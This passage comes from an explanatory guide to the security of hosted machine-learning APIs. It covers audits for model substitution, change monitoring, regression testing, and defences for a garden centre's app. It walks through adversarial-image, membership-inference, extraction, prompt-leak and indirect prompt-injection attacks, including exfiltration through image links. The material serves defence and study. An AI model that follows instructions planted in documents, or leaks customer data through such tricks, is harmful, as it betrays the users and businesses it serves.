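The match between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. If one model wrote both samples, D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the test shuffles the answers between the samples many times and recalculates D each time.

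With about 250 answers in each sample, the test typically detected a changed model 77.4% of the time. The changes included quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. In summer 2024 the team compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed.

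A difference in outputs does not prove that the provider has substituted a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also use different temperature settings (which control how random the answers are), default system prompts and software. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature 8% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only its reasoning effort had changed.

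A dishonest provider could also evade an audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the equality test did no better than chance. Benchmark scores also helped little, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model, which is another reason to keep tests private.

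Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. A sealed part of the processor signs a statement identifying the software and weights in use. In their test this reduced throughput by about 3% under heavy load, but the provider must agree to offer it.

### What continuous monitoring has found

Frequent checks can be very cheap if the API returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

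Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (model addresses at particular providers). Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, mostly at companies that host other people's models. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which the team followed for a combined 6.9 years. That is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year (at 95% confidence). Two providers declined to give details of suspected changes, and two others did not reply.

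Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only text. It finds prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied at the lowest temperature, so that a tiny change in the model makes it always choose one of them. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because it requires the first token the model writes.

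Unofficial resellers are much riskier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Such tests can misidentify a model, and the results may not apply to the other 14 services. Still, a developer should buy from the provider or from a reseller that documents where it sends requests.

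Customers who buy directly from a model's developer can still encounter faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, and says the company never lowers quality because of demand. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a status notice dating one bug from 5 August to 4 September. Specifying a dated model name would not have protected customers, because the bugs were in the system around the model.

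### A regression test for the garden centre

A regression test reruns old cases to find out whether something that used to work has broken. The garden centre could run one on its email sorter as follows:

1. Request a dated version of the model, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, because the provider can point an undated name at a newer version. Record the prompt and all settings.
2. Label about 500 private emails, including rare but serious cases such as reports of pesticide poisoning. Leave out any emails used to choose the prompt, since they make the old score look too good.
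3. Run the set, and save every answer and confidence score. After the provider removes the old model, these records will be the only basis for comparison.
4. Rerun the set every week and before any planned change. At 3,000 tokens per email and $1 per million tokens, each run costs $1.50.
5. Compare the results email by email.

Suppose the model changes and the next run gives these results:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
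|---|---|---|
| Right before | 400 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 58 |

Accuracy has fallen from 86.0% to 82.4%. As in the comparison of two prompts, only the 42 emails that one version alone got right matter. If the models were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀¹² C(42, k) / 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

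where C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k emails from 42. This is McNemar's exact test. The standard error of the paired difference is about √42/500, or 1.3 points, so the true fall is probably between 1 and 6 points.

If the centre had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 500 emails, the standard error would have been 2.3 points and p about 0.12. It might then have dismissed a real problem. The paired test is more sensitive because both models were tested on the same easy and difficult emails.

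A weekly test with a threshold of p < 0.05 would give two or three false alarms a year, and one with p < 0.01 about one every two years. After an alarm, the centre should repeat the run and then read the 30 new errors. If the model chose the right group but added an unexpected sentence, changing the prompt or the code that reads the answers may be enough. The centre should also read the other changed answers. If 30 emails had become wrong and 30 right, the test would not have raised an alarm, even though one of the new errors might be a missed poisoning.

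### Notice periods and migration

A dated version works only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image generators. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 and o3 got the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, as the section on fine-tuning described. Planning a migration that takes less than three months is therefore safer. A program can check for retirements by reading the "shutdown_date" field in OpenAI's list of models.

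The recommended replacement may change during the notice period. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. The company also scheduled its hosted testing platform and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November. Developers should keep their test cases, prompts and results in their own files.

Most parts of a customised system need some work before they can run on a new model:

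| Part | What to do |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Test the old prompt against a plain one, then optimise again if necessary |
| Confidence thresholds | Measure accuracy at each confidence level again and reset them |
| Stored embeddings | If the embedding model changes, recompute them all, because old and new ones are not comparable |
| Input patterns and classifiers trained on the old model's output | Retrain them, which for a BAR border could again take 520,000 calls |
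| Local models made with AReS | Keep using them, since they no longer call the service |
| Versions fine-tuned by the provider | Train a replacement from the saved data, or try a stronger model with a prompt |
| Safety | Repeat the checks for harmful answers and needless refusals, with the old model as the baseline |

The centre should start by running its full test set on the old model once more while that model is still available. It should then tune the new system on emails outside the test set and run the paired test once the system is finished. OpenAI also advises comparing speed and cost on representative requests. If the results are good enough, the centre can send a small share of live emails to the new model, have staff check the answers, and keep the old model as a fallback until the shutdown date.

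## Protecting a deployed application from hostile queries

An application can pass every regression test and still fail on inputs designed to make it fail, because the tests use the kinds of questions ordinary customers ask. Suppose the garden centre's app now refunds customers automatically when a photograph shows that a plant arrived diseased. Its chat assistant, which runs on a fine-tuned model, can look up orders, search the centre's documents and send emails.

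| What is at stake | Who can attack it | Who can fix the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, such as refunds | Anyone who can submit a photograph | The provider, by training a sturdier model; the developer, by making less depend on one answer |
| Private data used in training | Anyone who can query the model, directly or through the app | Whoever chose the training data and ran the training |
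| The developer's prompt | Any end user of the assistant | The developer |
| Documents and order records | Any end user, and anyone whose text the assistant reads | The developer |
| The right to act, such as sending emails | The same people, including strangers who email the centre | Mostly the developer; the provider can train the model to resist |

An attacker may also want to copy the model itself, which later sections cover.

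### Fooling a classifier with the help of a stand-in

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too faint for people to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient to find such a change. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker who sees only labels can get a good enough gradient from a stand-in model:

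1. Collect a few typical inputs and have the target label them.
2. Train a local model on the answers.
3. Shift each input in a direction that strongly affects the local model's answer, have the target label the new inputs, and retrain. Repeat several times.
4. Use the local model's gradient to alter the input x that the target should get wrong:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

L is the local model's loss for the correct label y, and ε is how much each pixel's value changes. The target often makes the same mistake as the local model, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

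Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a commercial service, MetaMind, and then attacked it as outsiders. Their stand-in model started from 150 images and was only 81.2% accurate, but 84.24% of the digits altered with its help fooled MetaMind's classifier. A second stand-in, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67.0% accurate, and 78.72% of the digits altered with its help fooled the classifier. After 800 queries to each, the same method fooled a classifier on Amazon's service 96.19% of the time and one on Google's 88.94% of the time.

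The team had set up these simple classifiers itself. With ε at 0.3, each pixel's brightness could change by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The rates therefore don't predict how often a faint change would fool a modern service.

Training a classifier on altered images protects it mainly against alterations of the size used in training. In the same study, a classifier trained with alterations of size ε = 0.3 mislabelled only 1.31% of images of the same strength made with the stand-in model, but one trained with ε = 0.15 mislabelled 71.25% when the attacker used ε = 0.4. A developer who can reach the model only through an API cannot apply this defence.

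### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker can also work without a stand-in model. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It makes small random changes that bring the image closer to the original photograph, keeping only those that leave the answer wrong. The result looks like the original but lies just across the boundary between two classes. Brendel and colleagues used this method on Clarifai's services for recognising brands and celebrities, relying only on the name each service returned. Most of the altered pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, although some had visible noise.

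Attackers who could see only a model's labels used to need many more queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured the difference in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), using a standard classifier of everyday photographs. They tried to force a particular wrong answer without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. The costs below use Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand calls, as quoted in the paper.

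| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the scores meant the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries, but it still worked because an attacker can rebuild a rough score from labels. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the model returned the label they wanted. The further an image is inside a class, the more often it keeps that label under noise, so the count rises and falls much as a confidence score would. Each estimate takes many queries.

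Many attackers can use any wrong answer. If the refund classifier has only two classes, "healthy" and "diseased", any mistake on a photograph of a healthy plant earns a refund. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested this easier kind of attack on image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. Their method starts from a type of pattern that image networks are especially sensitive to, which takes no queries to generate, and then reverses the pattern patch by patch. With the same 5% limit on each pixel and access only to labels, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average, which cost about five cents at $2.40 per thousand.

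*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks that use scores are still typically more efficient and more successful than those that use only labels. But hiding the scores gives little protection when 20 labels are enough for an attack to succeed.

A real attacker has problems besides the number of queries. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested three well-known score-based attacks against measurable requirements for real-world success, and found that the attacks met some requirements at the expense of others. The garden centre also has information beyond the photograph, such as whether the customer bought the plant and how many refunds they have already had. It can't rely on limiting uploads, though. If its app uses a provider's standard classifier, an attacker can open an account with the provider and perfect the photograph there.

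### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on scans from cancer patients, learning that someone's scan was in the training data reveals that they had cancer.

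The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they have trained on. The crudest version guesses that a record was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. When half the candidates are members, this guess is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

If a model has 100% accuracy on its training data and 60% on new data, the attacker would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

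Hiding a model's confidence scores does not prevent membership inference, although earlier attacks used those scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed this by measuring how much a record had to be altered before its label changed. Training examples tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so larger changes are needed to alter their labels. In logistic regression, where p is the confidence score, the distance to the boundary is |ln(p / (1 − p))| divided by a constant, so it carries exactly the same information as the score.

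The relationship also held well enough in neural networks. On one set of photographs, the crude guess was right 83.5% of the time, the attack using scores 88.1% and the label-only attack 88.0%. In a similar test, the label-only attack matched the score-based one after about 2,500 queries per record, which cost about $0.25 at the time.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores without changing the labels. On a set of Texas hospital records, it cut the accuracy of the score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, no better than chance. A label-only attack was 80.3% accurate with or without it. MemGuard had looked effective because its designers tested it only against attacks tuned on undefended models.

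The models in these experiments badly overfitted their small training sets, and half of the candidates were members. The attacks flagged nearly every member, so their 88% accuracy means they also flagged about 24% of the non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 96% of the people flagged would not be in the training data. *OSLO* (2024) also notes that earlier label-only attacks need many queries and struggle to find members without many false alarms.

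Two defences, a strong penalty on large weights and differential privacy, consistently reduced the leak, but both made the model much less accurate. Differential privacy limits and blurs each record's influence during training, so that adding one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of an undefended model only with ε above 100. At ε = 100 that factor is already about 10^43, which is too large to guarantee any privacy.

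Training only a new final layer on top of a network pre-trained on other data worked better, leaving the attacker no more accurate than the crude guess. A garden centre that trains a small classifier on purchased embeddings gets the same protection, at least for its own training examples.

### Recovering memorised text

A language model can also reproduce passages of its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered gigabytes of such text from open models. ChatGPT was more resistant because its makers had trained it to answer like an assistant. The team found a way to make it drop that style and produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. Training a model to act as an assistant can therefore hide memorised text without removing it.

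Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, proved that a model that passes a membership test is not necessarily safe from extraction, and vice versa. Let p₁ be the probability that the model produces a certain passage, and p₀ the probability that it would have done so without that passage in its training data. Membership inference depends on how far p₁ exceeds p₀, while extraction depends only on p₁.

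Detecting whether a text was in the training data and extracting that text are separate risks, as two hypothetical cases show. If training raises the probability of a standard legal notice from 0.50 to 0.52, its presence in the data is hard to detect, but anyone can get the model to write it. If training raises the probability of a customer's phone number from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, the ten-thousandfold increase may allow someone who already has the number to detect that it was in the data. Someone who doesn't have the number would need about 100 million attempts to extract it.

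Liu, Evans and Xiong measure extraction risk in bits. A model has b bits of security if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts, on average, to obtain any protected passage of a given length. If p is the highest chance of success in one attempt, then b = −log₂ p. A passage with a 0.001 chance of appearing in one attempt has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 attempts, so passing a single test is weak evidence that the model is secure.

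The sampling settings an API offers also affect the risk of leaking secrets. Some services let customers restrict the model to its k most likely tokens and raise the temperature until those are about equally likely. If the next word of a secret is only the third most likely, an attacker can set k to 3 and raise that word's probability to nearly 1/3. This is a worst case, because real attackers don't know the right setting for each word. An app can prevent attackers from changing these settings by fixing them on its own server.

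The team tested two open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and did not attack live services. GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, much as the garden centre's assistant learned from customer emails. The easiest passages to extract included form letters, notices and some very unusual passages. In a test on books with Llama, an attacker could extract 20% of passages at b = 32, or about 4.3 billion attempts. Training the model to follow instructions, and then to avoid copying text word for word, cut this to 0.4%.

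The centre should remove names, addresses and order numbers from emails before using them for fine-tuning. It can then give the tuned model the first half of some training emails, many times each, and check whether the model completes them. It can run the same test on the base model for comparison. If both models complete an email, the text is probably boilerplate, but if only the tuned model does, it probably memorised the text during fine-tuning.

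### Leaked prompts and planted instructions

An application can leak text that was never in a model's training data. The developer's instructions, the retrieved documents and the customer's question all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Providers train models to give the developer's instructions priority and to keep them private if told to, but this learned tendency can fail. A customer may extract the prompt as a translation, as a summary or a piece at a time, and a filter that searches replies for exact sentences from the prompt will miss all three.

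Retrieved documents pose a larger risk, because they may contain other people's data. Suppose the centre indexes all its customer correspondence and tells the assistant to discuss only the current customer's orders. The search may still fetch a neighbour's complaint because it closely matches the question, and the neighbour's privacy then depends on the model following that instruction.

Because instructions and other text reach the model in one sequence, an outsider can also give the assistant orders. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who doesn't need to use the app puts instructions in something the model will read later, such as a product review, a supplier's web page or white text in a PDF. When the assistant fetches that content to answer an innocent question, it may use its own permissions to carry out the planted instructions.

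The harm from an attack depends on what the assistant can access. An assistant that only answers questions about watering might give bad advice. If it can also read order records and send emails, instructions in a supplier's PDF could make it send customers' addresses to a stranger. Removing the email tool may not be enough, because data can leave in other ways. For example, the assistant could write a link to an image on the attacker's server and include the stolen text in the link's address. If the app displays images automatically, the customer's browser sends that text to the server when it requests the image.

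### What a developer can do without retraining the model

The developer's most reliable defences are in ordinary code, which a persuasive piece of text cannot talk round.

The centre should write its prompt as if it will be published, leaving out passwords, API keys and unannounced discounts. If the assistant has to offer a discount, a separate program can check whether the customer qualifies and return the code only if they do.

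The assistant should have no more access than the person using it. When it looks up an order, the customer number should come from the login session, not from anything the model writes. The document search should first remove everything the customer is not allowed to see, then rank the rest. Even if a planted instruction makes the assistant request another customer's order, the database will reject the request.

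An application can also separate reading a message from acting on it. A model with no tools can read an incoming email and return one of the centre's five groups, and ordinary code can then determine what happens next. A hostile email could still be filed in the wrong group, but the model can't pass on any instructions it contains. This works less well for tasks such as drafting a reply, where the model has to pass on free text.

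Some outputs are easy to check. The app can reject a refund larger than the purchase price, remove links to unknown sites, and send emails only to the address on the customer's account. Advice on pesticide doses is harder to check by rule, so the centre could quote the manufacturer's label instead of letting the model write the number.

A person should confirm actions that are expensive or hard to undo. The confirmation screen should show the actual recipient, amount and attachments, taken from the pending request, because an assistant under an attacker's control could also write a misleading summary. Staff who approve a hundred routine refunds a day will soon stop reading the details, so the centre should reserve confirmation for unusual cases.

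Limits on queries stop some attacks and barely affect others. With a cap of 50 photographs per customer per day, the 20 queries of the 2026 image attack could all be made in one day. A label-only membership test with 2,500 queries would take 50 days, and Ilyas and colleagues' 2.7 million queries would take 148 years. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish the last of these in about a year and a half, so the difficulty of opening an account also matters. Caps also limit the bill from an attempted attack.

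### Filters and attackers who adapt

Developers can also buy or build filters that look for hostile inputs. A filter may do well in tests with known attacks but badly once attackers know it is there. Blacklight, for example, compares fingerprints of incoming images and raises an alarm when too many are alike, because most attacks send long runs of similar images. In a test by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, it caught six earlier attacks 95% to 100% of the time and the basic versions of their own attack about 77% of the time.

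Liu, Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to each query so that the fingerprints no longer matched. Blacklight detected none of these attacks, so the centre would have had no warning of them. The attacks fooled the classifier on 41% to 43% of images within 100 queries, compared with 22% to 25% before the change.

Filters for planted instructions have a similar weakness, because they are usually classifiers themselves. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker sends 100 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can tell which messages the filter blocked will get through sooner. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate messages from customers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would reject 100 of every 10,000.

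A filter is still useful against casual abuse, and its alarms can show staff where to look. The permissions and checks behind it should be strict enough to prevent serious harm when it fails. To test them, the centre can turn the filter off and plant a harmless instruction, such as one to email a test address, in each kind of document the assistant reads. Staff can then check the logs to see whether the assistant tried to send the message and whether the code stopped it. The centre should repeat this test with its other safety checks whenever the model changes.

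## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

An attacker may want the model itself. They can train a copy that behaves like it, which the next section covers, or calculate its weights from its answers. Calculating the weights works almost perfectly for some simple models, but nobody has recovered all the weights of a large model this way. An operator can judge the risk mainly from the model's structure and the precision of its outputs.

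### Solving for a logistic regression

Suppose the garden centre has a logistic regression model that predicts whether a plant will die within a year. Its inputs are x₁, the hours of shade per day, and x₂, the number of waterings per week. As the first section explained, each score p gives a linear equation, ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β. There are three unknowns, so an attacker sends three queries:

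| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4502 | −0.2 | w₁ + β = −0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

The solution is β = −1, w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.5. The attacker needs one more query than there are features, and the queries must be independent. If the third input had been (2, 0), the attacker could have predicted its score from the first two scores and would have learned nothing about w₂.

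Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained themselves on Amazon's service. They recovered a 650-parameter classifier of handwritten digits in 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The recovered model matched the original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the model's size, not the amount of training data, so training such a model on millions of records would not make it harder to recover.

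An attacker can also recover a decision tree from its scores, even though there are no equations to solve. All inputs that end at the same leaf get the same score, so a change in the score shows that the input has crossed into another leaf. Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time and recovered a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree from the service BigML with 1,150 queries.

A final layer that a developer trains on purchased embeddings can be recovered in a similar way. The logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities is a linear function of the embedding, as in the two-feature case. Suppose the garden centre's app shows the scores for all 102 flowers, and an attacker can buy the same 768-number embeddings. The scores for 769 suitable photographs would be enough to recover the layer's 78,438 parameters, apart from a shift common to all classes that doesn't affect the answers.

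If the plant model returns only "dies" or "survives", the attacker has to look for the boundary between the two. With x₂ = 0 the answer changes at x₁ = 1.25, and with x₂ = 1 it changes at x₁ = 1.875. Each query halves the range left to search, so about 20 queries locate each point to within a millionth of the starting range. The two points fix the boundary line and therefore the ratios w₂/w₁ = −0.625 and β/w₁ = −1.25. The attacker can then reproduce every label but not the scores, because the overall scale of the parameters is still unknown. Doubling all three parameters would change the scores but none of the labels.

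Tramèr and colleagues tested a search of this kind on two-class models. It took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations took. With 827 queries, they could train a model that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs.

### Finding where a ReLU unit switches on

Most exact attacks on neural networks target ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. A network with one hidden layer of these units computes

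f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

f is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, f's slopes jump by an amount that depends only on that unit's weights.

For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. The unit switches at the point (1, 1). The attacker changes each input slightly and finds slopes of (4, 1) on one side of that point and (10, −2) on the other. The difference is (6, −3), so the unit's two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker can't separate the weights' scale from the factor of 3, but this doesn't matter, because doubling the numbers inside a unit and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's answers unchanged. If the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the constant b follows from the fact that the sum is zero at the switching point, so 2 − 1 + b = 0 and b = −1.

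Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, turned this into a practical attack:

1. Send inputs along a straight line and look for changes in slope. If a stretch contains only one change, extend the straight segments on either side and calculate where they meet.
2. At each switching point, measure the jump in slope for every input. This gives the unit's weights up to a common factor.
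3. Work out on which side the unit is on. The jump alone doesn't show this, because a unit with the opposite weights, on at the other side, would cause the same jump. The attack therefore starts from an input where the other units stay at zero and moves in a direction that affects only one unit. The output changes only if that unit switches on.
4. Solve for the output layer, which is now a set of linear equations.

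For handwritten-digit networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the recovered model gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the labels differed on two images.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attack to deeper networks. Once the researchers had the first layer, they could calculate its outputs and attack the second layer as if it were the first. But they could control the second layer's inputs only indirectly. About half of the first layer's units are off for any given input, and the weights leading from those units have no effect, so the researchers had to combine results from several switching points.

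Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one part in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. The team added a step that refines each layer before recovering the next. For a network with 100,480 parameters, the recovered model's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, can submit any real number as an input, and receives the raw output at 64-bit precision. Most image services fail at least two of these conditions because they accept only 256 levels per colour and return rounded probabilities or labels.

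The slowest part was finding the side of its boundary on which each unit is active. In the general case, the 2020 method had to try combinations of signs, and a layer with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ of them. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with measurements whose number grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, or polynomially. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier methods for recovering the weights still failed after the first few layers. It corrected these failures and completed the first attack that takes polynomial time from start to finish.

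### When the network returns only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, so they miss most switching points and can detect only those on the boundary between two classes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a unit switches.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first attack of this kind, but its running time grew exponentially. A month later a team that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a polynomial-time method. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, describe how it works:

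1. Find a point on the boundary by searching between two inputs with different labels, then follow the boundary until it bends.
2. Measure the direction of the flat piece on each side of the bend. The line or surface where the two pieces meet belongs to the unit's switching surface, but covers one dimension too few.
3. Find another bend caused by the same unit. Together the two bends determine the whole switching surface, and so the unit's weights up to a factor.
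4. Follow the boundary away from the bend in both directions. A unit that is on influences the layers after it, so the next bend from a later layer usually comes sooner on that side. Repeat this at many bends and take a majority vote.

The team tested the method on a 935,370-parameter classifier of small colour photographs and recovered every parameter. This was a proof of concept, not an attack through an API. The software calculated the boundary's directions from the network's actual weights, skipped the step of sorting bends by unit, and treated earlier layers as known. The classifier was also only 52% accurate, because networks of this simple type do poorly on photographs.

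Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioned the method's main claim. Some units in trained networks are on for practically every input. An attacker who never sees such a unit switch off can't recover its weights, and leaving it out spoils the recovery of later layers. They found that the number of queries needed to see certain units switch off grew exponentially with depth. They propose estimating the combined effect of the unit and the next layer, which is enough to reproduce the network's answers as long as the unit stays on.

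In September 2026 the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks that uses no inside information (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They replaced the fourth step above with a calculation on directions already measured, which needs no further queries. The table compares their attack with the earlier ones.

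| Attack | What the attacker saw | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw outputs | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw outputs | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw outputs | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Labels, with help from the actual weights | 4 | 935,370 | Not a black-box attack |
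| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion |

Ito and colleagues' target networks recognised digits or items of clothing and had only 16 units per hidden layer. The recovered versions gave the same label as the originals on at least 98% of test inputs, which were random noise rather than real images. Almost all the queries were used to find and measure bends, at about 265,000 per bend. At $1 per thousand calls, the smaller attack would cost $5.3 million and the larger one $106 million. The result shows that labels can be enough to recover a model's parameters, but it is not a practical threat, because anyone could train a digit classifier of this size for almost nothing.

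Other work from 2026 shows how hard it is to go further. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters. In their largest test, it still recovered no ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered 51 to 57 units with leaky ReLU, which passes on a small part of a negative sum instead of zero. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the polynomial-time attacks depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, so they do not apply to the paper's larger image networks, which compute with 16 bits.

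Exact recovery is therefore a small risk for an ordinary image classifier. The risk is greater for a small, fully connected network that returns unrounded scores, such as one that rates loan applications from a few dozen numbers.

### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked backwards from a language model's output. As in an image classifier, the last layer multiplies h hidden numbers by a matrix W to get the logits. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h lists, and h, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary.

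Take a model with four tokens and a width of 2. Its last layer, which the attacker can't see, is

| Token | Column 1 of W | Column 2 of W |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

Three prompts produce the hidden numbers (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), so the attacker receives these logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
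| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, which shows that the width is 2.

These two columns also form a version of the last layer, WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). A model with last layer WG and hidden numbers G⁻¹g would give the same logits, since WG·G⁻¹g = Wg, so the attacker cannot tell W from WG. The attacker has therefore recovered W up to a change of basis.

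Real answers contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of the others. The team therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. In five of the six open models tested, the number of patterns before a sharp drop in strength matched the model's width to within one. For the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

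### Getting the logits from a commercial API

No commercial service the team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also had a setting called logit bias, which lets a developer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushes it into the top five. The attacker can then compare its log-probability yᵢ with that of a reference token R, the model's normal first choice:

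z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

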